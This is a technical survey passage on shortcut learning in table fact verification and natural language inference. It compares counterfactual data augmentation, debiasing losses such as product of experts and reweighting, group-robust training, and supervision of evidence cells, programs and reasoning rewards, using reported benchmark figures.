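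They generated 5.9 million examples this way, along with 301,000 altered tables. A model that Eisenschlos and colleagues had trained on swaps, grammar and TabFact scored 81.0% on TabFact, but only 65.6% on a sample of the new examples and 58.8% on those with altered tables, so it was not reliable when a table contradicted the facts. Training on the new data before TabFact raised TabFact accuracy by 1.2 points. Without any TabFact labels, adding altered tables and paraphrases raised accuracy only from 64.9% to 65.3%. However, TabFact is a poor test of the benefit of altered tables because its own tables are unaltered.

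### Edits that change too little

Training on human-edited pairs seems less effective when compared with training on an equal number of ordinary examples. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had assembled and on random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Training on the edited data gave no advantage on MultiNLI, which neither model had trained on, and led to worse results on a challenge set that adds "and false is not true" to every statement. The edited data is also less varied, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data, because each edit repeats most of the original.

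Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how editing an example to change its label can make a relevant word look uninformative. Suppose the evidence is that two children are eating a pizza, and an editor makes "The two children are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". "Two" appears in both versions, once with each label, so it seems to have no bearing on the label. Yet changing "two" to "three" would also have made the statement false. Pairing has this effect on any unchanged word, whether the word is a shortcut cue or part of the meaning.

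They work this out for a linear model with several genuine features and one set of cues. If the edits change all the genuine features, the model gives the cues a weight of zero, as intended. If the edits change only some, it treats the unchanged ones like cues. Under simplifying assumptions, including equal variances and unlimited data, training on the edited data gives a larger error than training on the unedited data if the changed features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

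Real edits can have a similar effect. Joshi and He sorted the human edits to SNLI by type and trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples, half of them edits of one type. The columns show accuracy on different types of test edit.

| Edits in training | Replaced words | Inserted words | Number words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary pairs) | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
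| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on replaced words or on inserted words raised accuracy on the same type of edit and lowered it on the other types in the table. Replaced phrases are a broader category that overlaps with the others. Training on them raised accuracy on replaced and inserted words but lowered it on number words and negation. Mixing in more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed raised accuracy on MultiNLI.

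Editors have habits, just like the original writers. Statements with a negation word were more often contradictions in the edited data than in the original pairs. A model trained on the edited data scored 55.7% on MultiNLI statements that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, while one trained on ordinary pairs scored 63.3%.

The swaps that Eisenschlos and colleagues made change only names, numbers and dates, so no pair contrasts "more" with "less" or "tie" with "differ". The grammar does vary the comparison, which may be one reason it helped more than the swaps did.

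### Retraining on INFOTABS

Gupta and colleagues tried to fix the model's failures on their probes by fine-tuning it further on small numbers of edited examples, once with edited statements and once with edited tables.

| Further training | Standard test | Edited, same answer | Edited, answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tested on edited statements** | | | |
| None | 74.9% | 69.6% | 51.5% |
| 100 edited statements | 67.4% | 65.7% | 57.9% |
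| 300 edited statements | 67.2% | 66.3% | 57.5% |
| **Tested on edited tables** | | | |
| None | 74.9% | 69.7% | 44.0% |
| 100 edited tables | 69.7% | 75.0% | 50.4% |
| 300 edited tables | 67.3% | 74.2% | 52.1% |

Training on edited statements raised accuracy on reversed answers by about 6 points but lowered accuracy on the standard test by more than 7. Using 300 edited statements instead of 100 made no difference. Gupta and colleagues think the model depends on artifacts that hold in only one of the two kinds of data.

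Much of the loss from edited statements may have another cause, which is that the model's further training included no neutral examples. On the unedited versions of the test statements, all of them entailed or contradicted, accuracy barely changed (68.9% before and 68.4% after). Most of the loss on the standard test was therefore probably on neutral statements. TabFact has no neutral label, so the same retraining might do less damage there. This explanation fits edited tables less well, because training on them also lowered accuracy on the unedited entailed and contradicted examples, from 72.0% to 65.6%.

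### Mixing in ordinary examples

Continuing to train on ordinary data can prevent most of such a loss. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) tested this on SNLI with pairs written by a language model. The method first finds two-word phrases that predict a label, such as "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times in contradictions and never with another label. For statements containing these phrases, GPT-5-mini then edits the evidence just enough to change the label, leaving the statement the same. Two language models check each result, and the method keeps only those that both accept.

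The starting model, a small network called ELECTRA, got 89.4% of ordinary SNLI examples right, but it got both examples right in only 63.5% of 468 new pairs. A model given only the statement got 49.3% of single examples right, just under the 50% ceiling, and never got both examples in a pair right.

| Further training | Ordinary SNLI | Both examples in a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 63.5% |
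| Pairs only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Pairs and as many ordinary examples, redrawn on each pass | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary examples kept the whole gain and avoided most of the loss. But the test pairs were produced by the same procedure as the training pairs, so some of the gain may come from learning GPT-5-mini's editing patterns. Joshi and He's work suggests that the improvement would be smaller on other kinds of edit.

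### Pairs without retraining

A developer can also build the pair when the model is in use. In CRAFT, Pan and colleagues have a language model turn a statement into a contrasting one, reason separately from each, and combine the evidence into one verdict. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite the input so that only the cue changes, then take a weighted average of the predictions. They prove that some set of weights gives the best possible predictor among those that ignore the cue. But these weights depend on the training data, so in general a developer can't work them out from the trained model and unlabelled examples. Their practical version, which chooses among several weightings, performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data in which the cue did not predict the label.

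"Tie" could be reworded as "have the same number of wins". In the earlier model, "tie" adds −1.5 to the log-odds of entailment and the comparison adds 1 or −1. When two players have equal wins, the model gives the "tie" wording a 0.38 probability of entailment and the other wording 0.73. The average is 0.55, so the verdict correctly becomes "entailed". When their wins are unequal, the average is 0.17 and the verdict is still "refuted". If the model didn't compare the wins, the average would be the same for both tables, and only further training could help.

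## Changing the training objective

Developers can also keep the training data and change the loss, so that relying on the word "tie" no longer lowers the loss. Researchers call this debiasing. Many debiasing methods use a second model that is given only the cue, or is too weak to learn much else. Its predictions determine how much the main model learns from each example.

### Product of experts

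Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a cue-only model and freeze it, then train the main model in combination with it. If the cue-only model gives the labels probabilities b and the main model gives them p, the loss uses

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Product-of-experts training multiplies the main model's probability for each label by the probability from a second model that relies on the shortcut, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. After training, only the main model is used.

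Suppose the cue-only model gives every "tie" statement an 80% probability of being refuted, and the main model starts at 50%. The products are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for "refuted" and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for "entailed", so the combined prediction is 80% refuted. The main model's error signal is the gap between this prediction and the label:

| Training | "Tie" statement is refuted | "Tie" statement is entailed |
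|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product of experts | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If 80% of statements containing "tie" are false, the false statements push the word's weight one way with a total strength of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The true ones push it the other way with a total strength of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the main model gains nothing by learning to associate the word with either label.

In the two-input example, this lets the main model classify every statement correctly after the first step, as pairing does. But the average push on the comparison is only 0.032, the same as in ordinary training once the model has fitted the cue, so the gradient starvation remains. After 100 steps, the main model gives true ties a probability of 0.61 and false ones 0.46. It gets both right because no strong cue remains to outweigh the weak comparison.

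Clark and colleagues derive the formula from Bayes' rule, assuming that the cue and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known:

p(label | input) ∝ p(label | rest of input) × p(label | cue) / p(label)

The last factor doesn't matter when the labels are equally common, as they roughly are in TabFact.

They tested the method on MultiNLI with a planted cue as reliable as the hypothetical "tie". A token at the start of each statement matched the label 80% of the time in training and was random in the test set. Accuracy was 69.4% with ordinary training, 76.3% with the product, and 78.9% when the training tokens were also random.

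In a second version, another token showed when the cue was unreliable, which broke the independence assumption. The main model then learned to cancel out the cue-only model's contribution. Where the cue was random, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the cue indicated, when a third would have been right. To fix this, Clark and colleagues let the model learn how much weight to give the cue-only model on each input, which raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.8%.

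On real data, the cue was word overlap. The figures are for BERT, and the last row shows a simpler method that gives examples different weights.

| Training | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| Product of experts | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| Product with learned trust | 84.3% | 64.0% |
| Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% |

A higher HANS average could just mean that the model predicts "entailed" less often. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) trains the main model together with specialised cue models and reports accuracy separately for the two labels. On statements that reuse the evidence's words in any order, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 88.4% when the statement follows from the evidence and rose from 52.4% to 83.7% when it doesn't. The average rose by 10 points, so the model did get better at distinguishing the two labels.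 But on statements that are an unbroken run of the evidence's words and don't follow from it, accuracy rose only from 10.0% to 26.4%.

### Weighting the examples

Clark and colleagues' reweighting gives each example a weight of one minus the probability that the cue-only model assigns to the correct label. In the invented TabFact example, a false "tie" statement gets a weight of 0.2 and a true one gets 0.8. The 738 false statements then have a total weight of about 148, as do the 185 true ones, so "tie" no longer predicts the label.

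This works better than the product for the two-input example. If the weights are scaled to average 1, the cue's weight stays at zero and the push on the comparison stays at its starting value of 0.05.

Reweighting fails when the cue-only model's predictions are about equally uncertain for every example. Clark and colleagues added a token to MultiNLI examples that usually ruled out one of the three labels without indicating which of the other two was right. The cue-only model assigned the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights barely differed. Reweighting reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for the product.

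In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster and colleagues reweight the training claims without using a cue-only model. Before training, their method finds phrases that predict a label and gives extra weight to claims that contain such a phrase but have a different label. For "tie", an extra weight of about 3 on each true statement would restore the balance. On FEVER, the weighting reduced the share of "failed to" claims labelled "refutes" from 88% to 33%, the level expected by chance with three labels. A developer needs to know only that the cues are short phrases in the claim.

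To test the method, they built a symmetric version of part of FEVER. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence stating a contrary fact, then paired each claim with both pieces of evidence, so a model that ignores the evidence scores 50%. Reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on this set from 58.3% to 61.6% and lowered it on ordinary FEVER claims from 86.2% to 84.6%. An older network, ESIM, gained about as much but lost 4.8 points on ordinary claims.

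Some schemes instead reduce the weight of examples that contain a cue, whatever their label. *Less Learn Shortcut* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2022) does this for words that strongly predict one label, with lower weights for more predictive and more frequent words. True and false statements containing "tie" would generally get the same reduction, so 80% of their remaining weight would still be on false ones. The word would therefore still predict the label, although it would matter less in training.

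Du and colleagues' method raised the HANS accuracy of BERT trained on SNLI from 57.7% to 59.3%, with no loss on SNLI. When BERT was trained on MultiNLI, where only 0.25% of the training examples contain a word that the method counts as a cue, HANS accuracy barely changed (52.0% to 52.2%). HANS tests word overlap, though, so it does not directly test a method aimed at single words.

Despite its title, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) also uses weights that don't depend on whether the cue is right. With this training, a 14-million-parameter ELECTRA model agreed with a statement-only model on 45.0% of SNLI examples, down from 49.9%, and its accuracy fell by 0.2 points. This is weak evidence that the model relies less on cues, because Mathew reports two different accuracies for the statement-only model (57.7% and 45.8%) and the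 experiment on weighting strength is simulated.

### Less confident targets

A low weight means that the model learns less from an example. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, kept every example at full weight and changed the target. Their method, confidence regularization, first trains a "teacher" on the ordinary labels. It then makes the teacher's prediction less confident wherever the cue gives away the answer, and trains a new copy of the network to match the result:

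target for label j = tⱼ^(1−β) / Σₖ tₖ^(1−β)

Here t is the teacher's probability, and β is the cue-only model's probability for the correct label. If β is 0, the target equals the teacher's prediction, and if β is 1, all labels get the same probability.

Suppose the teacher is 95% sure of the right answer for every "tie" statement. β is 0.8 for a false statement, which makes the target 64% refuted, and 0.2 for a true one, which makes the target 91% entailed. The target probability of entailment averages 47% over all "tie" statements, so the word alone is little help in predicting the target. Every target still gives the right answer the higher probability.

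This depends on the teacher, because the new model is not trained on the original labels. If the teacher had relied on the word and assigned a true tie an 80% probability of being refuted, the target would still be 75% refuted, and the new model would learn the mistake.

Utama and colleagues compared the methods on BERT:

| Training | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
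| Ordinary | 84.6% | 61.1% | 85.8% | 57.9% |
| Product of experts | 83.0% | 69.2% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Schuster and colleagues' reweighting | – | – | 85.5% | 61.7% |
| Confidence regularization | 84.7% | 69.1% | 86.4% | 60.5% |

Confidence regularization raised HANS accuracy about as much as the product did, without losing accuracy on MultiNLI. Copying the teacher without the adjustment already raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%, so only part of the gain came from targeting the cue. Utama and colleagues traced the product's loss on MultiNLI mainly to examples that the cue-only model already solves, from which the main model learns little. Adding the cue-only model back at test time restored the lost accuracy but also brought back the original failure on HANS.

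The advantage shrinks when most of the data follows the cue. On the question pairs, overlap features alone are enough to classify almost 80% of the training examples correctly, so many targets are close to uniform. Accuracy on PAWS pairs that aren't duplicates rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%. The product reached 49.9% on those pairs, but its accuracy on true duplicates fell from 96.9% to 71.0%.

### Choosing the cue-only model

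These results depend on which cues the cue-only model captures. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019), which developed a similar method at the same time as Clark and colleagues, tested several such models. Hand-made overlap features worked best on HANS, while a statement-only model helped less because it can't detect overlap. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) used separate models for overlap, the statement's wording and sentence length.

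For TabFact, the obvious choice of bias model is one that sees only the statement, but Chen and colleagues' statement-only model scored 50.5%. If it gave every statement a probability near 0.5, multiplying its predictions by the main model's would be equivalent to ordinary training, and weighting examples by its predictions would give them all equal weight. To remove the shortcut based on "tie", a developer would have to suspect the word and count the labels of statements containing it, or use a method like Schuster and colleagues' that counts every phrase.

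A weak general model, meant to learn only the easy patterns, can sometimes replace knowledge of the cue. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) tested the product with both kinds of cue model. On HANS statements that reuse the evidence's words but don't follow from it, BERT's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 65.3% with hand-made overlap features and to 73.1% with a very small BERT. However, word overlap is common in MultiNLI, and a small model might not learn a cue that depends on a rare word like "tie".

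### Training for the worst group

Another approach sorts the training examples into groups by cue and label. For "tie", there would be four: statements with and without the word, each either entailed or refuted. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

loss = max over groups g of (average loss in g)

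A model that gives every "tie" statement a 0.2 probability of entailment has a loss of 0.22 on the false ones and 1.61 on the true ones. The objective counts only the larger loss, so a model that used only the word "tie" would do best by giving every "tie" statement a probability of 0.5, where both losses are 0.69.

The method needs a group label for every training example. These labels are expensive when people have to identify the cue, but a text search can find a cue such as the word "tie".

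Sagawa and colleagues tested it on MultiNLI, using negation words in the statement as the cue. The smallest of the six groups, entailed statements with a negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

| Training of BERT | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to convergence | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Worst-group, to convergence | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 82.8% | 66.0% |
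| Worst-group, stopped early | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The new loss barely helped when training ran to convergence, because BERT had fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. When every group's loss is close to zero, it hardly matters which one the method minimises. Stopping training early prevented this. A group of 185 true "tie" statements would be even easier to memorise.

### Repeating early mistakes

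Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid labelling the training examples by group. They train an ordinary model briefly, collect the examples it gets wrong, and train a second model on data that repeats those examples several times.

In the two-input example, the ordinary model's early mistakes are exactly the statements that contradict the cue, and including each of them four times would balance the data. Once the model relies more on the comparison than on the cue, it makes no mistakes to repeat, so its training has to stop before then.

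In practice, a model makes mistakes for many reasons. A model with 70% accuracy on TabFact's training set would get about 27,700 statements wrong, and the 185 true ties would make up less than 1% of them. The second model would also train repeatedly on other hard statements and on any that workers had mislabelled.

Averaged over four datasets, including MultiNLI with negation as the cue, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The gain closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary and worst-group training. But Liu and colleagues needed a small validation set with group labels to choose when to stop training the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it got wrong.

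### Retraining the last layer

If a network already represents both the word and the result of the comparison, changing how the last layer combines them may be enough. In the title of a 2022 paper, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson call last-layer retraining "sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations".

Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trains the whole network on one part of the data and then retrains only the classification layer on another. Using separate data makes sense given Sagawa and colleagues' result, since a network's loss on examples it has memorised is a poor guide to which features it can rely on. On standard image and text tasks, the method compared well with both worst-group training and repeating misclassified examples. It works with group labels on the training data or only on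 the validation data. Its one setting is the share of the data that each stage gets.

For "tie", the second stage could use statements for which the word doesn't predict the label. But the last layer can't look up cells, so this would help only if earlier layers had already compared them.

### Do the gains come from tuning?

Challenge sets often have no separate examples for choosing a method's settings. Clark and colleagues chose the settings for one variant using the test data, and acknowledged this as an important caveat. The variant adds a penalty that stops the model from ignoring the cue-only model. It reached 66.2% on HANS, less than the untuned product, so tuning can't explain the main gains on HANS. Like the product, confidence regularization has no such settings.

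Knowledge of the test can also enter through the choice of features. Clark and colleagues gave their cue-only model two overlap features that closely match the rules HANS tests: whether all the statement's words appear in the evidence, and whether they appear there as an unbroken sequence. The gains with a very small BERT suggest that such a close match isn't essential. Results also vary between runs. In Utama and colleagues' comparison, the product's HANS score had a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

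### What remains inside the model

Mendelson and Belinkov checked whether debiased models still represent the cue. They trained a linear classifier to detect it from BERT's output vector and measured extractability by description length, as Lovering and colleagues did. A score of 1 means the vector doesn't help the classifier detect the cue, and higher scores mean the cue is easier to extract. The table shows results for word overlap on MultiNLI, with HANS accuracy on statements that share words with the premise but don't follow from it.

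| Training of BERT | Extractability of overlap | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| General pre-training only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Reweighting, very small BERT | 4.9 | 74.0% |

The models that relied less on overlap for their predictions represented overlap more clearly. Robustness and extractability were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of cue and dataset, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none would be significant at the usual 5% level on its own. Varying the strength of a single reweighting method gives better evidence, since extractability rose as the weighting became stronger.

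Mendelson and Belinkov point out that a more visible cue isn't necessarily a fault, and a model that compares cells also needs the word "tie". The product may also directly make the cue more visible. In the two-input example, the main model's own cue weight becomes slightly negative, about −0.15 after 100 steps, as it corrects for the cue-only model, and it has to detect the word to make that correction. However, later training on ordinary labels could easily turn the word back into a shortcut.

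*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) found that the other methods it tested made several cues easier to extract than ordinary training did, while its own method, DCT, made them harder to extract.

### Replacing one cue with another

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted two cues in artificial datasets and gave the debiasing method information about only one. Some of their tasks resemble comparing table cells. In the simplest, the model received two sequences of ten numbers and had to predict whether the first number of one was greater than the first number of the other. The disclosed cue was a particular number somewhere in the input, and the withheld cue was a match between numbers near the ends of the two sequences.

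The table shows how often BERT's verdict agreed with each cue, where 50% means no reliance, and its accuracy on data with neither cue.

| Task and training | Known cue | Hidden cue | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first numbers, ordinary | 98.6% | 53.4% | 94.5% |
| Compare first numbers, product | 50.2% | 60.3% | 94.0% |
| Compare sums of five numbers, ordinary | 97.8% | 60.6% | 83.0% |
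| Compare sums of five numbers, reweighting | 49.9% | 90.4% | 80.1% |
| Test a sum for divisibility, ordinary | 97.9% | 68.7% | 49.9% |
| Test a sum for divisibility, product | 50.2% | 99.2% | 50.0% |

Product of experts and reweighting both removed reliance on the known cue but increased reliance on the hidden one in all six tasks that Ravichander and colleagues tried. Confidence regularization increased reliance on the hidden cue in only three. A score on a challenge set for the known cue would not have shown this increase. In TabFact, a model that stopped using the word "tie" as a cue could start refuting statements whose numbers don't appear in the table.

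They also ran the tasks with the known cue alone. Accuracy on the simplest comparison, tested without the cue, rose from 86.7% with ordinary training to 95.2% with the product and 95.5% with reweighting. On the sums, it fell from 85.3% to 69.8% with the product and 83.2% with reweighting. On divisibility, it stayed at 50% because BERT had not learned the task and removing the cue did not help it do so.

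## Supervising the evidence and the steps

A model that has stopped relying on the word "tie" still has to learn the comparison, and a correct-or-incorrect label does little to help. For each example, developers can also supply which cells matter, what to do with them, or whether each reasoning step is right.

### What each annotation adds

The table shows what an annotator could supply for "Greg Norman and Billy Mayfair tie in rank", and which wrong rules would still fit.

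| Annotation | For this sentence | Wrong rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Refuted | Compare any other column; refute every "tie" |
| Relevant rows | Norman's and Mayfair's | Find these rows, then compare wins or refute every "tie" |
| Relevant cells | The 1 and the 2 under "Rank" | Find these cells, then refute every "tie" |
| Program | eq( hop( filter_eq(Player; Greg Norman); Rank ); hop( filter_eq(Player; Billy Mayfair); Rank ) ) | None, if running the program produces the verdict |
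| Executed result | 1 and 2, then False | None, on the same condition |

The golf table's 30 cells form 435 pairs, so identifying one pair takes up to 8.8 bits, compared with one bit for the verdict. But a model can find these two cells by matching words, since both names and "rank" appear in the table. The cells also don't determine which test to apply to them. "Greg Norman ranks above Billy Mayfair" is true and depends on the same two cells, which contain 1 and 2.

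It also matters how the model arrives at its verdict. Suppose a model outputs cells and a verdict side by side, and training adds up two losses:

loss = loss(verdict) + λ · loss(cells)

A model can bring the second loss to zero by matching words to find the cells, without improving the first loss, if it still refutes every claim that contains the word "tie". To make the verdict depend on the cells, a developer can hide the rest of the table from the part of the system that judges the claim, or compute the verdict by running a program.

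### Extracting the evidence first

Two of the researchers who probed the INFOTABS model went on to try the first option. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Right for the Right Reason*, split the work between two networks:

g(table, statement) → relevant rows

h(relevant rows, statement) → verdict

They avoided a single network for both tasks because irrelevant rows and the label could then influence which rows it selects.

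Five crowd workers marked the relevant rows for each statement without seeing its label, producing 81,282 annotations for 16,248 training pairs. The extractor, a RoBERTa-large classifier, takes the statement and one row at a time as input and classifies the row as relevant or not. A nine-row table therefore gives nine labels per statement, and such a classifier is usually trained with binary cross-entropy on each label.

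The extractor's F1 score on the standard test set rose from 69.4% to 84.5% when the irrelevant rows used in training were those most similar to the statement, three for each relevant row, instead of randomly chosen ones. Random rows probably let the extractor rely on matching words.

The next table gives results on three test sets. In the second set, small edits to the statements had turned true ones false and false ones true.

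| Measure | Standard | Edited statements | New topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction F1, best method without row labels | 75.8% | 75.7% | 68.8% |
| Extraction F1, trained on row labels | 84.5% | 86.6% | 72.6% |
| Extraction F1, people | 88.6% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Verdict accuracy, whole table | 74.9% | 65.6% | 64.9% |
| Verdict accuracy, extracted rows | 77.3% | 71.2% | 68.9% |
| Verdict accuracy, rows chosen by people | 78.8% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
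| Verdict accuracy, people | 84.0% | 83.9% | 79.3% |

Extraction helped most on the edited statements and the new topics. The whole-table model also used an older way of turning rows into sentences, so not all of the gain comes from extraction. Accuracy was 1.6 points higher on the standard set and 3.9 points higher on the edited one than with an earlier method that kept the four rows most similar to the statement.

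The sixth row of the table is the best test of whether the shortcut is gone. The judging network was given only rows that people had chosen, but it still lost 7.2 points when the statements were edited, while people lost 0.2. Reliance on the wording would explain this drop, since the network still receives the whole statement. Gupta and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between the network and people to missing common sense and background knowledge, but that doesn't readily explain the drop, because the edited statements need much the same knowledge.

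In INFOTABS, each row holds one fact, so choosing a row is almost the same as choosing a cell. But a row of the golf table holds six cells, so a network given the right two rows could still compare the wrong cells, such as wins. The extractor can also leave out a necessary row, as it did 312 times on the standard test set, and the judge may then have to rely on the statement's wording alone.

Some of the extractor's own errors look like shortcuts. For "Dazed and Confused was directed in 1993", it selected the row that names the director, apparently because of the word "directed". The extractor can be trained with less annotation. With row labels for 20% of the training pairs, extraction F1 came within five points of the score with full supervision.

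### Right verdicts with the wrong cells

A model asked to name its evidence may not have used that evidence to reach its verdict. In *Table-Text Alignment*, Ho, Kumar and colleagues (2025) marked the smallest set of cells that settles each of 372 claims about tables in scientific papers. They started with 868 claims and dropped many as unclear or unusable. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the claims, got 88% of the verdicts right but never named exactly the right cells. When an F1 score of at least 50% was enough for the cells to count as right, it got both the verdict and the cells right for 30% of the claims.

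This is only weak evidence of a shortcut. Models rarely have to list cells by row and column number, and more than one set of cells can settle a claim. A second annotator's choices matched the first's with an F1 of only 78.0%. The opposite mismatch also occurred. On 10.5% of the claims, Llama 3.1 70B met the looser standard for cells but gave the wrong verdict.

Supplying the right cells along with the table raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score for verdicts from 53.2% to 63.0%, but lowered Qwen 2.5 72B's from 83.5% to 81.9%. Finding the cells was apparently not the main difficulty for the larger model.

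Training a model to explain its verdicts in words doesn't reliably help either. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) found in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that this training can make models less dependent on cues when training data is scarce, but tends to make them more dependent when data is plentiful.

### Running code

A program ties the verdict to the table more tightly. Chegini, Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *RePanda*, trained a 7-billion-weight model to translate each TabFact statement into one line of code for pandas, a Python library for tables. The line for Norman and Mayfair might be:

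`df[df['Player'] == 'Greg Norman']['Rank'].item() == df[df['Player'] == 'Billy Mayfair']['Rank'].item()`

Running it gives False, which becomes the verdict. The training loss covers every token q of the code:

loss = −Σ log P(qₜ | earlier tokens, statement, table)

If the model writes "Wins" where the training code has "Rank", its loss goes up, even though both versions return False. The word "tie" can still affect the result, but only through the code the model writes, which a person can read.

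DeepSeek-Chat, a model with 671 billion weights, wrote a query for each training statement, so people did not write any of the code. Initially, 79.3% of the queries returned the right label. After two rounds of corrections, 95.7% did (88,299 queries).

| Training and output | TabFact | True claims made from WikiTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 67.9% | 74.1% |
| Code, without repair | 78.0% | 74.4% |
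| Code, with repair | 84.1% | 84.7% |

"Repair" means that when code fails to run, a model receives the error message and tries again, up to four times. On 600 new claims, half of them false, the system got 87.0% right and TAPAS got 60.2%.

The 16-point gain over verdict-only training on TabFact probably overstates the benefit of code. Eisenschlos and colleagues' larger TAPAS model reached 81.0% without writing code, so the verdict-only version here was weak. The small model also learned from a much larger one, which scored 82.6% on the same test.

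Code can also run correctly but mean something other than what was intended, as with the spurious programs that a search finds. In the first round of corrections, DeepSeek-Chat received the faulty query and the label, with instructions to make the query's result match the label. This added 10,851 queries to the training data.

One of the published examples of a successful correction has this flaw. The statement is that Jean Behra was the only driver to use the same constructor in two races in a row. The corrected code returns True, which is the right label. It checks whether Behra won two consecutive races in a BRM, but not whether any other driver did something similar, which the word "only" requires.

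A query that compares the wrong column for Norman and Mayfair also passes the check against labels, because it still returns False. Running each query on a second table, such as a copy in which both players have rank 1, would catch that mistake.

### Rewards for cells and calculations

Training can also reward a language model for the evidence in its written reasoning. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, did this for pictures of tables, using Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B. The model cites each cell with its row, column and value, shows any arithmetic, and then answers. Its reward is

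r = r_answer + 0.5 · r_cells + 0.5 · r_calculation + 0.5 · r_format

r_cells = 2 × correctly cited cells / (cited cells + reference cells)

The other three parts are each 0 or 1. The calculation reward applies only to arithmetic questions, so a test of whether two ranks are equal would presumably earn nothing from it. The rewards for some possible responses about Norman and Mayfair would then be:

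| Response | Answer | Cells | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the ranks, compares them, refutes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Cites the wins, compares them, refutes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Cites the ranks, refutes because of "tie" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Cites the ranks, accepts | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The cell reward favours reading the ranks over reading the wins, which a reward for the verdict alone would not do. But it doesn't distinguish a model that compares the ranks from one that cites them and then judges the statement false because it contains the word "tie". If 80% of "tie" statements are false, the average reward is 2.0 for comparing the ranks and 1.8 for relying on the word. Without the cell reward, the averages are 1.5 and 1.3, so the incentive to compare is 0.2 in both cases.

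Jiang and colleagues tested the rewards separately, starting from the same partly trained model:

| Reward | TabFact | INFOTABS | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 89.73% | 78.93% | 85.01% |
| Answer and cells | 89.80% | 78.26% | 85.11% |
| Answer and calculation | 89.48% | 79.31% | 85.39% |
| All | 90.08% | 78.63% | 85.45% |

These differences are very small. On TabFact's full test set, the standard error at this accuracy would be about 0.27 points.

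Training the model on written demonstrations before using any rewards raised TabFact accuracy from 77.5% to 87.5%, while rewards without demonstrations raised it only to 78.2%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the right answers and wrote 10,000 demonstrations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked the cited cells, the reasoning and the answer in each. It approved 8,025, including 1,382 of the 2,000 for TabFact. This approach needs no new human annotation if the source tables already have labels. But the experiments didn't include a comparison with demonstrations that contained only verdicts, so it isn't clear how much the cited cells contributed.

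The full training reduced errors from 405 to 290 on a sample of questions and a separate test of coloured cells. In 133 of the remaining errors, the model had the right evidence but made a mistake in the calculation, comparison or inference. Errors in locating cells fell from 27 to 18. (A language model sorted most of these errors into categories.)

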